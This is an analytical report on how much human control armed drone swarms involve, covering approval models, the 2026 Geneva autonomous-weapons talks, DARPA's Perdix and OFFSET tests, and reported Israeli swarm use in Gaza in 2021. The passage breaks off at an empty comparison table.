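# Drone swarms in combat and in military programs: how much human control they claim and how much they describe

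## What a person can authorize when a swarm attacks

A drone swarm is a group of drones that exchange information and divide tasks among themselves. Reports of armed swarms in combat go back to 2021, and several governments now pay companies to build larger ones. The armies and companies involved nearly always say that a human decides when to use lethal force. Outsiders can seldom check this. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that public information does not always establish how far people took part in an individual attack. The claim can also mean different things, because a person can give an order at several points in an attack, knowing a great deal about the target or almost nothing.

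### Swarms and massed drones

Journalists and officials use the word "swarm" loosely. *Drone Swarms* (2026), an analysis from the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, sorts large drone attacks by where the coordination happens. A hundred drones that take off together and fly preprogrammed routes are a large salvo. If planners have synchronized the routes, the attack may look coordinated from the ground even though the drones never communicate. In a swarm, the drones exchange information in flight, reassign targets after losses, and change their behavior as a group.

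By that test, the best-known mass drone attacks of the war in Ukraine were not swarms. Russia sends hundreds of Shaheds (long-range attack drones of Iranian design that explode on impact) in a single raid, mixed with decoys, but Militarnyi found no public evidence that they divide targets among themselves or reorganize in flight. In Operation Spiderweb, on June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 FPV drones, small aircraft that pilots fly using video from an onboard camera. The operation worked because of eighteen months of planning, and the drones did not act as a group. A single loitering munition (an armed drone that waits over an area and destroys itself when it attacks) is not a swarm either, however little help it needs from a pilot.

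Militarnyi's definition of a swarm includes "limited human control", but separating coordination from control is more useful here. Drones can divide a search among themselves and still wait for a person to order every attack, while a single drone can pick its own target. A swarm makes one person responsible for many drones at once. It also adds task allocation, in which software assigns each drone's tasks, including which one attacks and when.

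### The decisions inside one attack

Commanders start an attack by choosing an area, such as a stretch of trench or a square on a map, and a kind of target, such as tanks, artillery or soldiers. They can make both choices hours before the drones arrive, and their information may be out of date by then.

Then a person or a program has to find an object in that area and identify it, for example by classifying a shape on camera as a truck. Accepting the truck as a target is a separate decision, though the two are easily confused. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Correctly identifying a truck doesn't establish that an attack on it would meet these requirements. The truck may belong to a farmer, or stand beside a house full of people.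 The law also protects soldiers who surrender, but from above, a soldier trying to surrender can look much like one who has been fighting.

The next step is assigning a drone to the target, which can also be the order to attack. If the software sends a drone to the truck and the drone attacks on arrival, no person makes a later decision. Weapon release is the moment when a bomb drops or an attack drone commits to its final dive. Many drones rely on terminal guidance, software that steers them to a target over the last stretch. If a person picked the target and the software only keeps the drone on course through radio jamming, the person still chose the target. But if the software loses the target and starts searching again, it may steer the drone to a different one.

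The last item is the chance to stop the attack, which requires a working radio link, a current picture and enough time. A drone that dives from 100 meters away at 20 meters a second leaves a person five seconds to act.

### One trench attack under three kinds of approval

In a hypothetical case, a lieutenant has eight drones, two with cameras and six with explosives, and wants to attack a 300-meter trench. Six soldiers occupy it. Two operate a machine gun, and another lies wounded and has lost his rifle. A pickup truck is parked behind the trench.

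Approval of each target means that someone sees a particular object or person and orders the attack on it. The camera drones fly along the trench and send pictures to the lieutenant's tablet. The software draws a frame around the machine gun. She looks at it and orders the attack, and the software sends the nearest armed drone. She does the same for the pickup after checking that soldiers are unloading ammunition from it. When a frame appears around the wounded man, she declines. The software handles the searching, flying, assigning and steering, but no drone dives at anything she has not looked at.

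A person who approves a zone names an area and a kind of target in advance, and the drones attack what they find there that fits. The lieutenant draws a box around the trench, ticks "soldiers" and "vehicles", sets a limit of thirty minutes and presses start. Six men and a pickup fit the description, but there are only six armed drones, so the software selects which of the seven to leave alone. The wounded man survives if the designers programmed the software to recognize someone who is out of the fight, or if he happens to come last in its ranking. If a civilian car pulls up behind the trench in the twentieth minute, it also fits the description, and the lieutenant has already approved the attack on it.

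A person who approves only the launch has no part in what the drones attack afterwards. Here the lieutenant orders the drones to take off toward the enemy's lines. A technician loaded software with a list of target types weeks earlier, and the drones attack whatever matches the list, whether in the trench or before they reach it.

| Decision | Approval of each target | Approval of a zone | Approval of launch only |
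|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the area | Person | Person, in advance | Roughly, through the direction of flight |
| Choosing the kind of target | Person | Person, in advance | Earlier software settings |
| Detecting and identifying | Software, with a person checking | Software | Software |
| Accepting the target | Person | Software | Software |
| Assigning a drone | Usually software | Software | Software |
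| Weapon release | After a person's order on that target | Software | Software |
| Chance to stop | While the link and the time last | Only if someone is watching and the link works | None |

Authorizing a zone differs from authorizing a launch only in degree. A small zone with one kind of target and a short time limit restricts the drones a good deal, but a zone 40 kilometers wide, with every kind of military object selected, gives the lieutenant hardly more control than ordering the drones to take off.

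The statement "a human authorizes the strike" is true of all three versions, but it covers very different decisions. A person might tap a picture to approve one dive at one machine gun, draw a rectangle on a map to approve half an hour of attacks inside it, or give a launch order that covers everything after takeoff. Claims of machine independence can be just as imprecise. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports on a Swedish drone that selected its own target but relied on a map that a person had drawn. If that is accurate, the drone chose the object within limits set by a person, and a headline could emphasize either fact. For any such statement, it helps to ask what the person had seen when the order went out.

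A human is commonly said to be *in the loop* if no attack happens without a person's order, and *on the loop* if the attack goes ahead unless a person stops it. The lieutenant is in the loop if she approves each target. If she approves a zone, she is on the loop as long as she has a live picture and a stop button. If jamming cuts the link, the label no longer fits because she can't stop the attack. Speakers also use the first label loosely. Someone who counts the start of the mission as "a person's order" can say a human is in the loop when she has approved only a zone, even though the drones choose every target.

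### Meaningful human control

Critics of autonomous weapons most often appeal to *meaningful human control*. The phrase has no agreed definition, but the core idea is that people must know enough about an attack, and have enough influence over it, to answer for it. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), campaign groups and many governments want a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that operate without such control or target people.

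Lists of what the control consists of overlap a good deal. Knowledge usually comes first. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), from an international coalition of campaign groups, treats users' working understanding of the system as a key component, and holds that nobody can bear meaningful responsibility for a weapon without meaningful control over it. Other elements are limits on the attack and the power to intervene. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the treaty talks in Geneva, picks out four from a draft then under discussion:

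- a responsible chain of command that can assess whether the attack complies with the law;
- limits on the scale, place, duration, type of target and number of engagements;
- assurance that only a human can change the target and the mission parameters;
- the ability to deactivate the weapon.

Approving each target would satisfy most versions of this standard, provided the lieutenant has time to look properly. People disagree about approving a zone. Her box, her ticks and her thirty minutes are limits of the kind in the second item, so a government could plausibly call the attack controlled. The opposing view is that she controls the conditions and leaves the killing of particular people to a program. The disagreement is over whether control has to occur at the moment of attack or can occur earlier, during planning. On September 2, 2026, the British delegate told the Geneva meeting that measures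 of control may operate at different points in the chain of command, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). That position allows for control at the planning stage.

The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. It would also limit other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and military radars. The lieutenant could then no longer tick "soldiers". She could not select the pickup either, because only its use makes it a military objective, and that use can change. The paper's example is a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and returns to civilian service before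 the strike.

### The American definitions

The United States uses a different phrase. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (version of January 25, 2023) requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive sets no fixed level and does not require a person to approve each target. The appropriate level can vary with the weapon, the mission and the surroundings. Sari (2026) points out in a paper on target selection that the directive defines an operator as "a person", so a human being must make any assessment it reserves to the operator.

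The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. A *semi-autonomous* weapon, once active, is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Its software may search, track, identify, point out candidates, time the shot and steer the weapon in, so long as the selection stays with the operator. An *autonomous* weapon can select and engage targets with no further input after activation. An *operator-supervised autonomous* weapon is an autonomous one whose design lets operators step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. (Some autonomous weapons need a special review by senior officials, which a waiver can set aside.)

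In the trench example, the drones are semi-autonomous if the lieutenant approves each target. They are autonomous if she approves a zone, and also operator-supervised if she has a usable way to stop them. If she approves only the launch, they are autonomous without supervision. The wording about specific groups makes some cases hard to classify. Suppose she sees the six soldiers on her screen, marks them all as one target and lets the software decide who gets hit first and by which drone. She has selected a group, so the weapon could remain semi-autonomous although she never made a separate decision about the wounded man. If she instead approves attacks on any soldiers who turn up in the zone, the software selects the targets, though the two orders might look almost the same on a tablet.

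The American categories are in dispute. Tan (2026) argues for an update in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* and describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### The Geneva text of September 2026

States have argued over autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. From 2024, a group of government experts led by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch drafted elements for possible rules. Their working draft of December 18, 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The draft under discussion in March 2026 used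 the phrase "context appropriate human judgment and control" for the human role, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint.

By July the draft required human judgment and control and set out practical measures to achieve them, which Human Rights Watch later listed. The ICRC urged states to keep that level of detail. In the last week of talks, several governments attacked parts of the text. They disagreed about whether a weapon had to be predictable, explainable and traceable, and in what sense. According to the United Nations transcript, Ukraine, which was fighting a drone war at the time, defended predictability and reliability as common sense. The United Kingdom preferred to drop "traceable" because engineers use the word for reconstructing how a system reached an output, not for tracing a weapon back to an accountable person. On September 3 the chair moved the paragraphs on the human role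 from the formal meeting to an informal evening session, according to the next day-by-day record, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Washington wanted flexibility on the exercise of human judgment, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

The group adopted its nonbinding report by consensus in the early hours of September 5. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. By the same account, states including Russia and the United States cut references to design and development, ethical considerations, international law beyond humanitarian law, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.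 Some of the content of those last four references survived. In den Bosch, presenting the report a week later, described a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

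One late change may have been to the word order. On September 1, Human Rights Watch had asked that the word "human" apply to both "judgment" and "control". On the final evening, Türkiye's delegate said the text referred to "control and human judgment", and In den Bosch later used the same order. If the adopted passage reads that way, a government could argue that only the judgment has to be human and that technical limits on the weapon can provide the control. The evidence for this wording is thin, because both remarks come from speech-recognition transcripts that the UN does not treat as official records, and Human Rights Watch's summary has "human control and judgment".

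According to the United Nations transcript of that evening, Türkiye said that the text's references to control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. It added that the text allows autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has authorized beforehand. On this reading, approving a zone is acceptable.

The chair also recorded how the group understood its description of an autonomous weapon. Whether a system fits depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended. A particular formation that the attackers have identified counts as a group of targets that people chose. If people name only a class of targets, and the system works out which objects belong to it and engages them, the system fits the description. The lieutenant's box with its ticks would therefore make her drones lethal autonomous weapons under the text. Because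 the test is capability, the description also seems to cover a swarm that can attack by itself but whose operator is approving each target that day.

Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the treaty's review conference, which ended on November 21, 2026, gave government experts two years to develop an instrument on the matter and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty remained possible. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. Nearly 100 states had pushed for binding rules, while opponents included the United States, Russia and Israel, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). For now, existing humanitarian law applies to swarms, but the CCW has no protocol that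 specifies what a person must know or approve before a swarm attacks.

### How much each kind of source can prove

People who make claims about human control know different parts of an attack and have different reasons to talk about it. Physical evidence and original records deserve the most weight on the points they can settle. Wreckage can show whether a drone carried a camera, a computer able to run recognition software, and a radio. If a recovered drone has no means of receiving orders, nobody approved its target in flight. A log or screen recording may show when an order arrived. Hardware is weaker evidence of how soldiers used a drone on a given day, because many drones have more than one mode. Footage of the explosion is weaker still, because a burning truck looks the same under all three kinds of approval.

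The best source for the order of events is usually a soldier who took part in the mission and can describe what appeared on the screen, what he pressed and what the drones did next. His account is more credible if it includes the date, the number of drones and the name of the person who confirmed the target, and if someone else in the unit has told a reporter the same thing. But the soldier may not know what the software was doing, and the army or the manufacturer may have chosen which soldier spoke and which mission he described.

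A ministry's statement that a human must approve every attack is fair evidence of its policy, but it doesn't reliably show what a unit did under fire with its radio link jammed. Officials also have secrets to keep and a reputation to protect, so a soldier's detailed account of an attack is better evidence than an official's general assurance about it.

Companies know their own designs best, but they tend to describe what a product can do, sometimes in a version they haven't delivered yet. The same company may also advertise autonomy to buyers and human control to journalists, because armies pay for drones that work without a pilot and the public wants to hear that a person is in charge. A company's statement is more credible when it is specific and when it is awkward for the company to make to that audience.

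Ten articles that rest on one interview are no stronger evidence than the interview itself. They are often slightly weaker, because details get lost and a drone that "can attack without an operator" is reported as having done so. If a report doesn't mention an operator, there may still have been one. A photograph of a soldier holding a tablet doesn't show what he approved with it.

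## American swarm tests and how many attacks one operator can approve, 2016–2021

In two American projects, Perdix in 2016 and OFFSET from 2017 to 2021, one or a few people directed about a hundred small robots working together. People gave orders to the group, and software worked out how the robots would carry them out. Neither project tested whether a person could approve each robot's attack, a task that takes longer with every added target.

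### Perdix, 2016

In October 2016, three F/A-18 Super Hornet fighter jets released 103 Perdix drones over China Lake, California. A Perdix weighs 290 grams, has a wingspan of 30 centimeters and can fly for just over 20 minutes. Engineering students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed the original, and the university's Lincoln Laboratory adapted it so that jets could eject it from their flare dispensers. The Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office ran the test with the Navy.

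Perdix was a swarm in the strict sense. According to the Strategic Capabilities Office's *Perdix Fact Sheet*, every drone communicated with every other and the swarm had no leader, so it could carry on when drones joined or dropped out. The Department of Defense's announcement lists collective decision-making, adaptive formation flying and "self-healing" among the behaviors the drones demonstrated.

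Operators directed the swarm by calling "plays", as a sports coach does. A play might be to watch a field, and the drones decided among themselves how to do it. The drones could not choose a different play, so the office argued that operators could predict the swarm's behavior without managing each aircraft. An operator would know what the group was trying to do, but not necessarily which drone would do which part. Neither document gives the number of operators or a record of their orders.

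William Roper, who directed the office, was describing plans when he stressed that humans would always be in the loop in the department's future battle network. The fact sheet names only surveillance missions for Perdix, and neither document describes an attack, so the test contained no lethal decision for a person to make or hand over. Popular Science's *The Pentagon's new drone swarm heralds a future of autonomous war machines* reported that Roper had emphasized "that there was a human in the loop", which presents his statement about future systems as a description of the test.

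### OFFSET and orders by tactic

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics program (OFFSET) in 2017. According to the launch announcement, preserved in I-Connect007's *OFFSET Envisions Swarm Capabilities for Small Urban Ground Units*, robots were getting cheaper and more capable, but the main obstacle was that soldiers had no good way to direct large numbers of them. The announcement described groups of more than 100 robots and a library of more than 100 tactics. DARPA's *OFFSET* page sets the goal at upwards of 250 small aircraft and ground robots for small infantry units in cities.

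Two companies, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN, built complete swarm systems for DARPA's OFFSET program, according to Microwave Journal's *Teams Demo Swarm Tactics in Fourth Major OFFSET Field Experiment*. DARPA held six field exercises at military training sites. In the second, at Fort Benning, Georgia, the robots located points of interest and formed a perimeter around an urban objective, according to DARPA's *Teams Test Swarm Autonomy in Second Major OFFSET Field Experiment* (2019). DARPA's *OFFSET Swarm Systems Integrators Demonstrate Tactics to Conduct Urban Raid* (2020) describes the third as an urban raid. The last took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021).

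The Raytheon BBN team gave control to one "swarm commander", who wore a virtual reality headset and saw the town as a three-dimensional model with an icon for each robot. The team wrote a mission plan in advance, and the commander started its phases by pressing virtual buttons. The commander could then add orders, which the team called tactics. A typical tactic was to "Surveil" a building.

The commander could name the vehicles for a tactic, select a group by its label, or leave the choice to the software. In the last case, a program called the dispatcher picked vehicles that were near the building and had the right equipment. Each vehicle then planned its own route and tried to get around obstacles. A drone with a low battery could call for a replacement and fly home. The software therefore allocated tasks unless the commander intervened, which took time.

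Even here, the "one commander" relied on colleagues, who changed batteries, watched for safety problems and ran the dispatcher from another area. One team member told the commander which plan and tactics to issue. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes five roles on another OFFSET team, including a commander who followed events on a screen without directing the swarm, an operator who turned the mission plan into tactics, and an engineer who monitored the radio network and the robots' condition.

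### Measuring the commander's workload

At the final exercise, researchers from the Raytheon BBN team measured how hard the job was during twelve shifts over eight days (Adams, Hamell and Walker, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, 2023). The two commanders, who mostly took turns, had both helped develop the system. Both had worked on the project since October 2017 and used the interface for three to eight hours a week. In four of the twelve shifts every vehicle was simulated, because rain had forced the team to move into a hotel conference room.

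The commander on duty wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that picked up speech. A meter on the table measured noise. Every five seconds, a program used these signals to estimate overall workload from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted 60 or more as overload. About every ten minutes, an experimenter also asked the commander to rate workload, stress and fatigue from 1 to 7.

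Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377, or about 3 percent, were in the overload range, but the share was higher in some periods. On November 16, with distinguished visitors watching, the team wanted as many vehicles moving as possible. The commander launched 74 real vehicles in the first 35 minutes, some of them more than once, and 16 percent of the estimates from that period showed overload. After the visitors left, the share fell below 5 percent.

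Much of the strain on the commander came from technical problems, so a large swarm that worked properly could be easier to run than a small one with faults. Vehicles blocked one another near the launch area, and the commander wrote new orders to free them. The longest unbroken overload, four minutes and fifteen seconds, came the next day, when the radio network kept failing and the commander struggled to get orders through to about 30 simulated vehicles.

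Adams and colleagues' data support the conclusion that two experts who had helped build the system could keep a large group of robots on task with short spells of overload, a narrower answer than the "Yes!" they give to the question in their title. They tested no ordinary soldiers. The figure of 103 vehicles for November 16 counts every different vehicle the commander used over the shift, including simulated ones. In the largest shift, the team had 190 vehicles available, 50 of them simulated, and deployed 110, but two commanders shared the work. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* reports up to 250 vehicles deployed simultaneously, well above the paper's figure for that shift.

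The workload measurements are rough. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used a model's values for visual workload, which was probably a large part of the job. The noise meter malfunctioned on every shift. The researchers had trained the program that estimated workload on a different task, supervising a single simulated aircraft, and stress seems to have raised its estimates of physical effort. One commander described feeling "red lined" when the job required a constant stream of detailed orders. Julie Adams said in an Oregon State University interview, *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, that neither commander had ever felt unable to continue.

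### Supervising movement and approving attacks

Supervising the movement of robots in an exercise differs from approving lethal attacks. At Fort Campbell, printed square codes represented both enemies and noncombatants. When a robot's camera read a code, the software looked up what it stood for and displayed an icon in the commander's headset. Robots "neutralized" hostile codes over Bluetooth. Nobody had to judge whether a real person or building was a lawful target, and a mistake by the commander would not have killed anyone.

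As a swarm grows, the work of approving targets also grows faster than the work of giving orders. Toward the end of the visitors' stay, the commander prepared one tactic meant to occupy nearly sixty vehicles. An order sending sixty drones to look at buildings takes little longer to give than an order for six. But if the sixty drones find sixty possible targets, someone who approves each target has sixty pictures to judge. Better software can reduce the number of orders, but it can reduce the number of judgments a person makes only by automating some of them.

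DARPA's underground robot competition, a civilian contest, gives some idea of how useful such checking is and how much work it takes. Each team had one human supervisor while its robots searched tunnels for objects. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team that planned for very little human involvement until its supervisor noticed that the robots sometimes reported objects in the wrong place or as the wrong type. The team then gave the supervisor more ways to step in. It found that the supervisor's workload rose substantially as the fleet grew, and had to improve the interface to reduce it.

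Recent work offers little evidence on how quickly one operator can approve attacks. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), Hunt, Landowska and colleagues showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated swarms of 4 to 24 drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewers had to name its color. They did worse when the swarm had just grown by eight drones or more, while smaller changes made little difference. The task was only to watch, and Hunt and colleagues point out that real operators would spend more time assigning tasks and handling new problems. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations, still cites the OFFSET result as its field evidence that one person can supervise 100 robots. Neither OFFSET nor the clip experiment timed anyone approving a target.

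### The arithmetic of approvals

Even without a measured time, we can calculate how many attacks one operator could approve for different assumed times. If judging one target takes *t* seconds and the chance to attack lasts *W* seconds, one operator can approve at most *W*/*t* targets, rounded down. For example, if each judgment takes 20 seconds and the targets will be gone in two minutes, the limit is six.

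The 20 seconds is an assumed time for the operator to look at the picture, check the surroundings and decide. A tank alone in a field might take less, while a pickup behind a trench could take several minutes if the operator has to wait to see who unloads it. The table gives the total time for one operator working without a pause.

| Targets | 5 seconds each | 20 seconds each | 60 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
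| 3 | 15 s | 1 min | 3 min |
| 8 | 40 s | 2 min 40 s | 8 min |
| 25 | 2 min 5 s | 8 min 20 s | 25 min |
| 100 | 8 min 20 s | 33 min 20 s | 1 h 40 min |

Approving each of three targets looks practical at any of these speeds, unless the targets are about to disappear. A hundred targets can take longer to approve than the drones can fly. The small drones in OFFSET could fly for 10 to 20 minutes on a battery. In 20 minutes, an operator who takes 20 seconds per target can judge 60 only if the first one appears at takeoff. To judge all hundred, she would have to average one every 12 seconds for the whole flight.

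These are upper limits, because they leave no time for a frozen screen, a question to a superior or the kind of problems that overloaded the commanders at Fort Campbell. They also include judgments that end in a refusal. If half of what the software flags turns out to be tractors, wrecks or civilian cars, the operator with two minutes still looks at six pictures but approves only three attacks.

The timing of targets matters as much as their number. Suppose eight targets each stay in view for one minute, and an operator needs 20 seconds to judge each one. If all eight appear together, she can judge three before the rest disappear. If they appear 20 seconds apart, she can judge all eight. If a new target appears every 10 seconds, she falls behind and over a long attack will miss about half, however the software sorts her queue.

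Planners could stagger the arrivals by sending the drones in smaller groups or having some circle until the operator is ready. But circling drains the battery, and a staggered attack gives up the advantage of hitting many targets at once. The operator could instead approve the targets one by one and release all the drones together at the end. With 25 targets at 20 seconds each, however, she would have looked at the first one more than eight minutes before the drones dive, and with 100 targets, more than half an hour before. That delay may not matter for a parked radar, but a truck could have left and an ambulance could have taken its place.

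More operators would raise the limit in proportion, but swarms are meant to let one person run many drones. If 100 targets are available for two minutes and each judgment takes 20 seconds, an army needs 17 operators, or 34 if two people have to agree on every attack.

Operators of armed drones would also have to keep out of one another's way. In the largest OFFSET shift, the two commanders divided the town between them, and neither could see the other's orders until the software had assigned those orders to vehicles. When both worked on the same side of town near the end, they had to coordinate by talking. Under the same conditions, two operators of armed drones could send two drones at one truck, or each approve an attack that posed a small risk to the same house without anyone adding up the two risks.

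The remaining way to go faster is to approve several targets at once. One picture may be enough to approve an attack on six soldiers firing from the same trench, but not on 25 vehicles scattered across a town. An operator who approves all 25 with one button press has not looked at most of them, and is close to approving a zone rather than individual targets.

Dividing the time by the number of attacks can also test a claim about a past operation. If an army reports that one operator personally approved 40 attacks in two minutes, that leaves an average of three seconds for each. Either she decided very quickly, or she made many of the decisions before the two minutes began, or one approval covered more than one target.

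## Israel's reported drone swarm in Gaza, May 2021

In May 2021, during eleven days of fighting with Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a company of Israeli paratroopers flew groups of small drones over Gaza to look for hidden targets such as rocket launchers. Writers on drones often cite this as the first use of a swarm in combat. The earliest detailed accounts suggest that people decided what to attack, but don't describe who approved a particular attack or what that person had seen. Some later accounts don't mention any human role.

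### Where the story comes from

Most of the published detail comes from a few reports. Tamir Eshel wrote a long account for the defense news site Defense Update. A link in Daily Alert, a news digest, dates it to June 13, about three weeks after the ceasefire. New Scientist followed with a report that other outlets had picked up by early July. The Israeli news site Walla interviewed the company's commander, whom the press may identify only as Major "Mem", after a Hebrew initial. *In apparent world first, IDF deployed drone swarms in Gaza fighting* (Gross, 2021) relayed that interview in The Times of Israel on July 10 and added what the newspaper had learned during the fighting.

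The only participant identified is Mem, and only by that initial. The army kept the operation secret during the fighting and later allowed the press to publish only part of it, so Mem's account may leave out a good deal. Eshel names no source, but his detail about equipment and procurement suggests that the army or the manufacturer briefed him. If so, his account and Mem's are less independent than they look.

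### The company and its equipment

According to Defense Update, the army converted a combat support company that had fired mortars into a "seek-and-destroy" company. Elbit Systems, an Israeli arms manufacturer, supplied the drones and integrated the system under the defense ministry's research directorate and the army's ground command. Israel's security agency and specialized army units gave the company tools to search their intelligence databases. Mem told Walla that a year of preparation and exercises preceded the campaign, and Gross reports that the company kept refining its methods with Elbit during the fighting.

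Eshel describes one Elbit drone, the THOR, at length but doesn't say that it flew in May. The THOR has several rotors and a day-and-night camera, carries up to 3 kilograms and can fly for 75 minutes within 10 kilometers of its base. Eshel also mentions other drones for indoor reconnaissance, long surveillance of city streets and "kinetic effects", which means attacks. In August, StrategyPage (2021), a military news site, noted that Israel had not revealed the model and that it was "probably" the THOR. Later, the same article drops the "probably" and describes "Thor swarms" finding the launch sites.

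The drones sent their pictures to Torch 750, a command system that soldiers use on tablets. It compares new pictures with intercepted communications and other stored intelligence, and it has tools for spotting anomalies that might indicate a hidden enemy. It can also pass one unit's target to another unit with a suitable weapon. Eshel lists a guided mortar round, Elbit's Iron Sting, among the weapons such a company can use. The round had passed its acceptance tests only that March, and he doesn't claim that the paratroopers fired it in Gaza.

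The best-known figures, "over 30 missions" and "dozens" of targets destroyed, first appear in Defense Update. Mem's "more than 30 sorties" matches the number of missions but probably comes from the same army count. The origin of "dozens" is less certain, because Eshel applies it to targets, while Gross, summarizing the Walla interview, applies it to the times the company used its drones. Neither writer says how many drones were in a group, how many soldiers controlled them or how many people the attacks killed.

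Eshel also says the company went into action on May 6, "as the fighting in the south erupted". Fox News gives the usual dates for the conflict, May 10 to the ceasefire on May 21. Eshel also describes a fifteen-day conflict, which fits a start on May 6, so the earlier date isn't a typing error. He may have counted some earlier violence, or the company may have started flying before the campaign. He doesn't explain the discrepancy, and it is a reason for some caution about his other details.

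### The paratroopers and the Ghost Unit

Many retellings credit the drones to a different unit, which the army calls the multidimensional unit and which is nicknamed Refaim, or Ghosts. Lappin (2020) reported in *IDF's mysterious new elite unit could revolutionize battlefield* that the army formed this experimental force in the summer of 2019, combining elite infantry, tank and air force personnel to find and destroy targets quickly. Eshel describes the paratroopers' drone company as a parallel development. Gross adds that the company worked from concepts the Ghost Unit had developed.

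The Jerusalem Post placed the Ghost Unit inside the Paratroopers Brigade. United With Israel's *IDF Reveals Ghost Unit Drone Swarms Pinpoint Rocket Launchers in Gaza* says the Ghost Unit itself operates the drones. TurDef's *Israel Uses AI-Controlled Drone Swarms in Combat* describes Mem as a company commander in the Ghost Unit but, in the same paragraph, quotes a description of his company as part of the Paratroopers Brigade. Janes' *IDF forms first 'multi-dimensional' unit* reported that soldiers from that brigade were to join the multidimensional unit, which helps explain the confusion.

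Confusing the Ghost Unit with the paratroopers matters for the question of human control. Writers have described how the Ghost Unit authorizes its attacks, but those descriptions don't establish what the paratroopers did in May 2021, even if the paratroopers had borrowed the Ghost Unit's ideas.

### From finding a target to attacking it

The clearest account of what the drones did comes from The Times of Israel's own information. Small groups of quadcopters (four-rotor drones) flew over the southern Gaza Strip, each watching a particular patch of ground. After a rocket or mortar launch, "other armed aircraft or ground-based units" attacked the launch site. In this version, the drones' part in the attack ended before any weapon was fired. Aircraft and artillery crews ordinarily fire on an order, so the account implies that a person approved each target.

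Gross doesn't say how much the person approving each target knew. The armed groups, Gross writes, had hidden launchers in schoolyards and home gardens. An officer might have watched live video of the garden before ordering the attack, or might have received only a map coordinate and word that a rocket had just been fired from there. Both count as approval of each target, but only the officer with the video could have seen a child come out of the house. Gross also doesn't say whether software or a soldier watching a screen spotted the launch.

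Defense Update offers the strongest evidence of a human decision. Eshel writes that the company located the enemy, designated targets, assessed them at its command post, struck "the targets selected for engagement" and then checked the damage. Selecting some targets presumably meant rejecting others, and the assessment took place at a command post, where officers work. Eshel also explains that requests for fire could take hours to pass up through headquarters. The new approach authorizes company commanders to order and approve attacks themselves, with their own weapons or with supporting artillery, ships and aircraft.

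Eshel seems to mean that the company commander or one of his officers approved the targets, but the passage about the commander's authority describes the general concept, not a particular attack in May. Eshel doesn't say whether the officers judged targets one at a time or accepted several together. He ends by crediting the whole sequence, including the assessment at the command post, to "drone swarms". Someone who read only that last phrase could conclude that the drones had done the assessing.

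The company's workload would have allowed an officer to approve each target individually, so it had no obvious need to let software choose. Even if "dozens" meant ninety targets, thirty missions would average three targets each. An officer who spent a minute on each target would need three minutes per mission, which is consistent with Eshel's statement that the whole process took minutes. But some nights may have been busier than average, and having time to approve every target doesn't prove that anyone did.

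Mem said that the swarms "collected precise intelligence and assisted other drones to carry out attacks on the targets". By his account, the weapons were on other drones, but the quotation does not make clear whether those drones belonged to his company, whether each had its own pilot, or whether they received targets directly from the searching drones. A pilot may have checked the target again through the attacking drone's camera, or the drone may have flown automatically to a coordinate without that further check.

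Israeli censorship makes it harder to tell which drones carried weapons. Until 2022, Israel barred the media from reporting on its use of armed drones, according to Michigan Public's *Eyewitnesses in Gaza say Israel is using sniper drones to shoot Palestinians* (2024). Mem's mention of attacking drones was published anyway, so the restriction was not absolute. Still, a journalist who knew in 2021 that the company's own drones carried explosives might not have been free to report it, so the phrase "other armed aircraft" is weak evidence that those drones were unarmed.

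New Scientist's version, as other outlets relayed it, gives the drones the largest role. According to International Business Times' *Future Combat*, the army used swarms to "seek, identify and attack" Hamas militants. Taken literally, this could mean that a person approved a zone, or only the launch. It could equally be a loose way of saying that the army used drones while finding and attacking people. The article doesn't describe either a person or a drone accepting a target.

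| Step | The Times of Israel's own information | Defense Update | Mem's interview | New Scientist, as relayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
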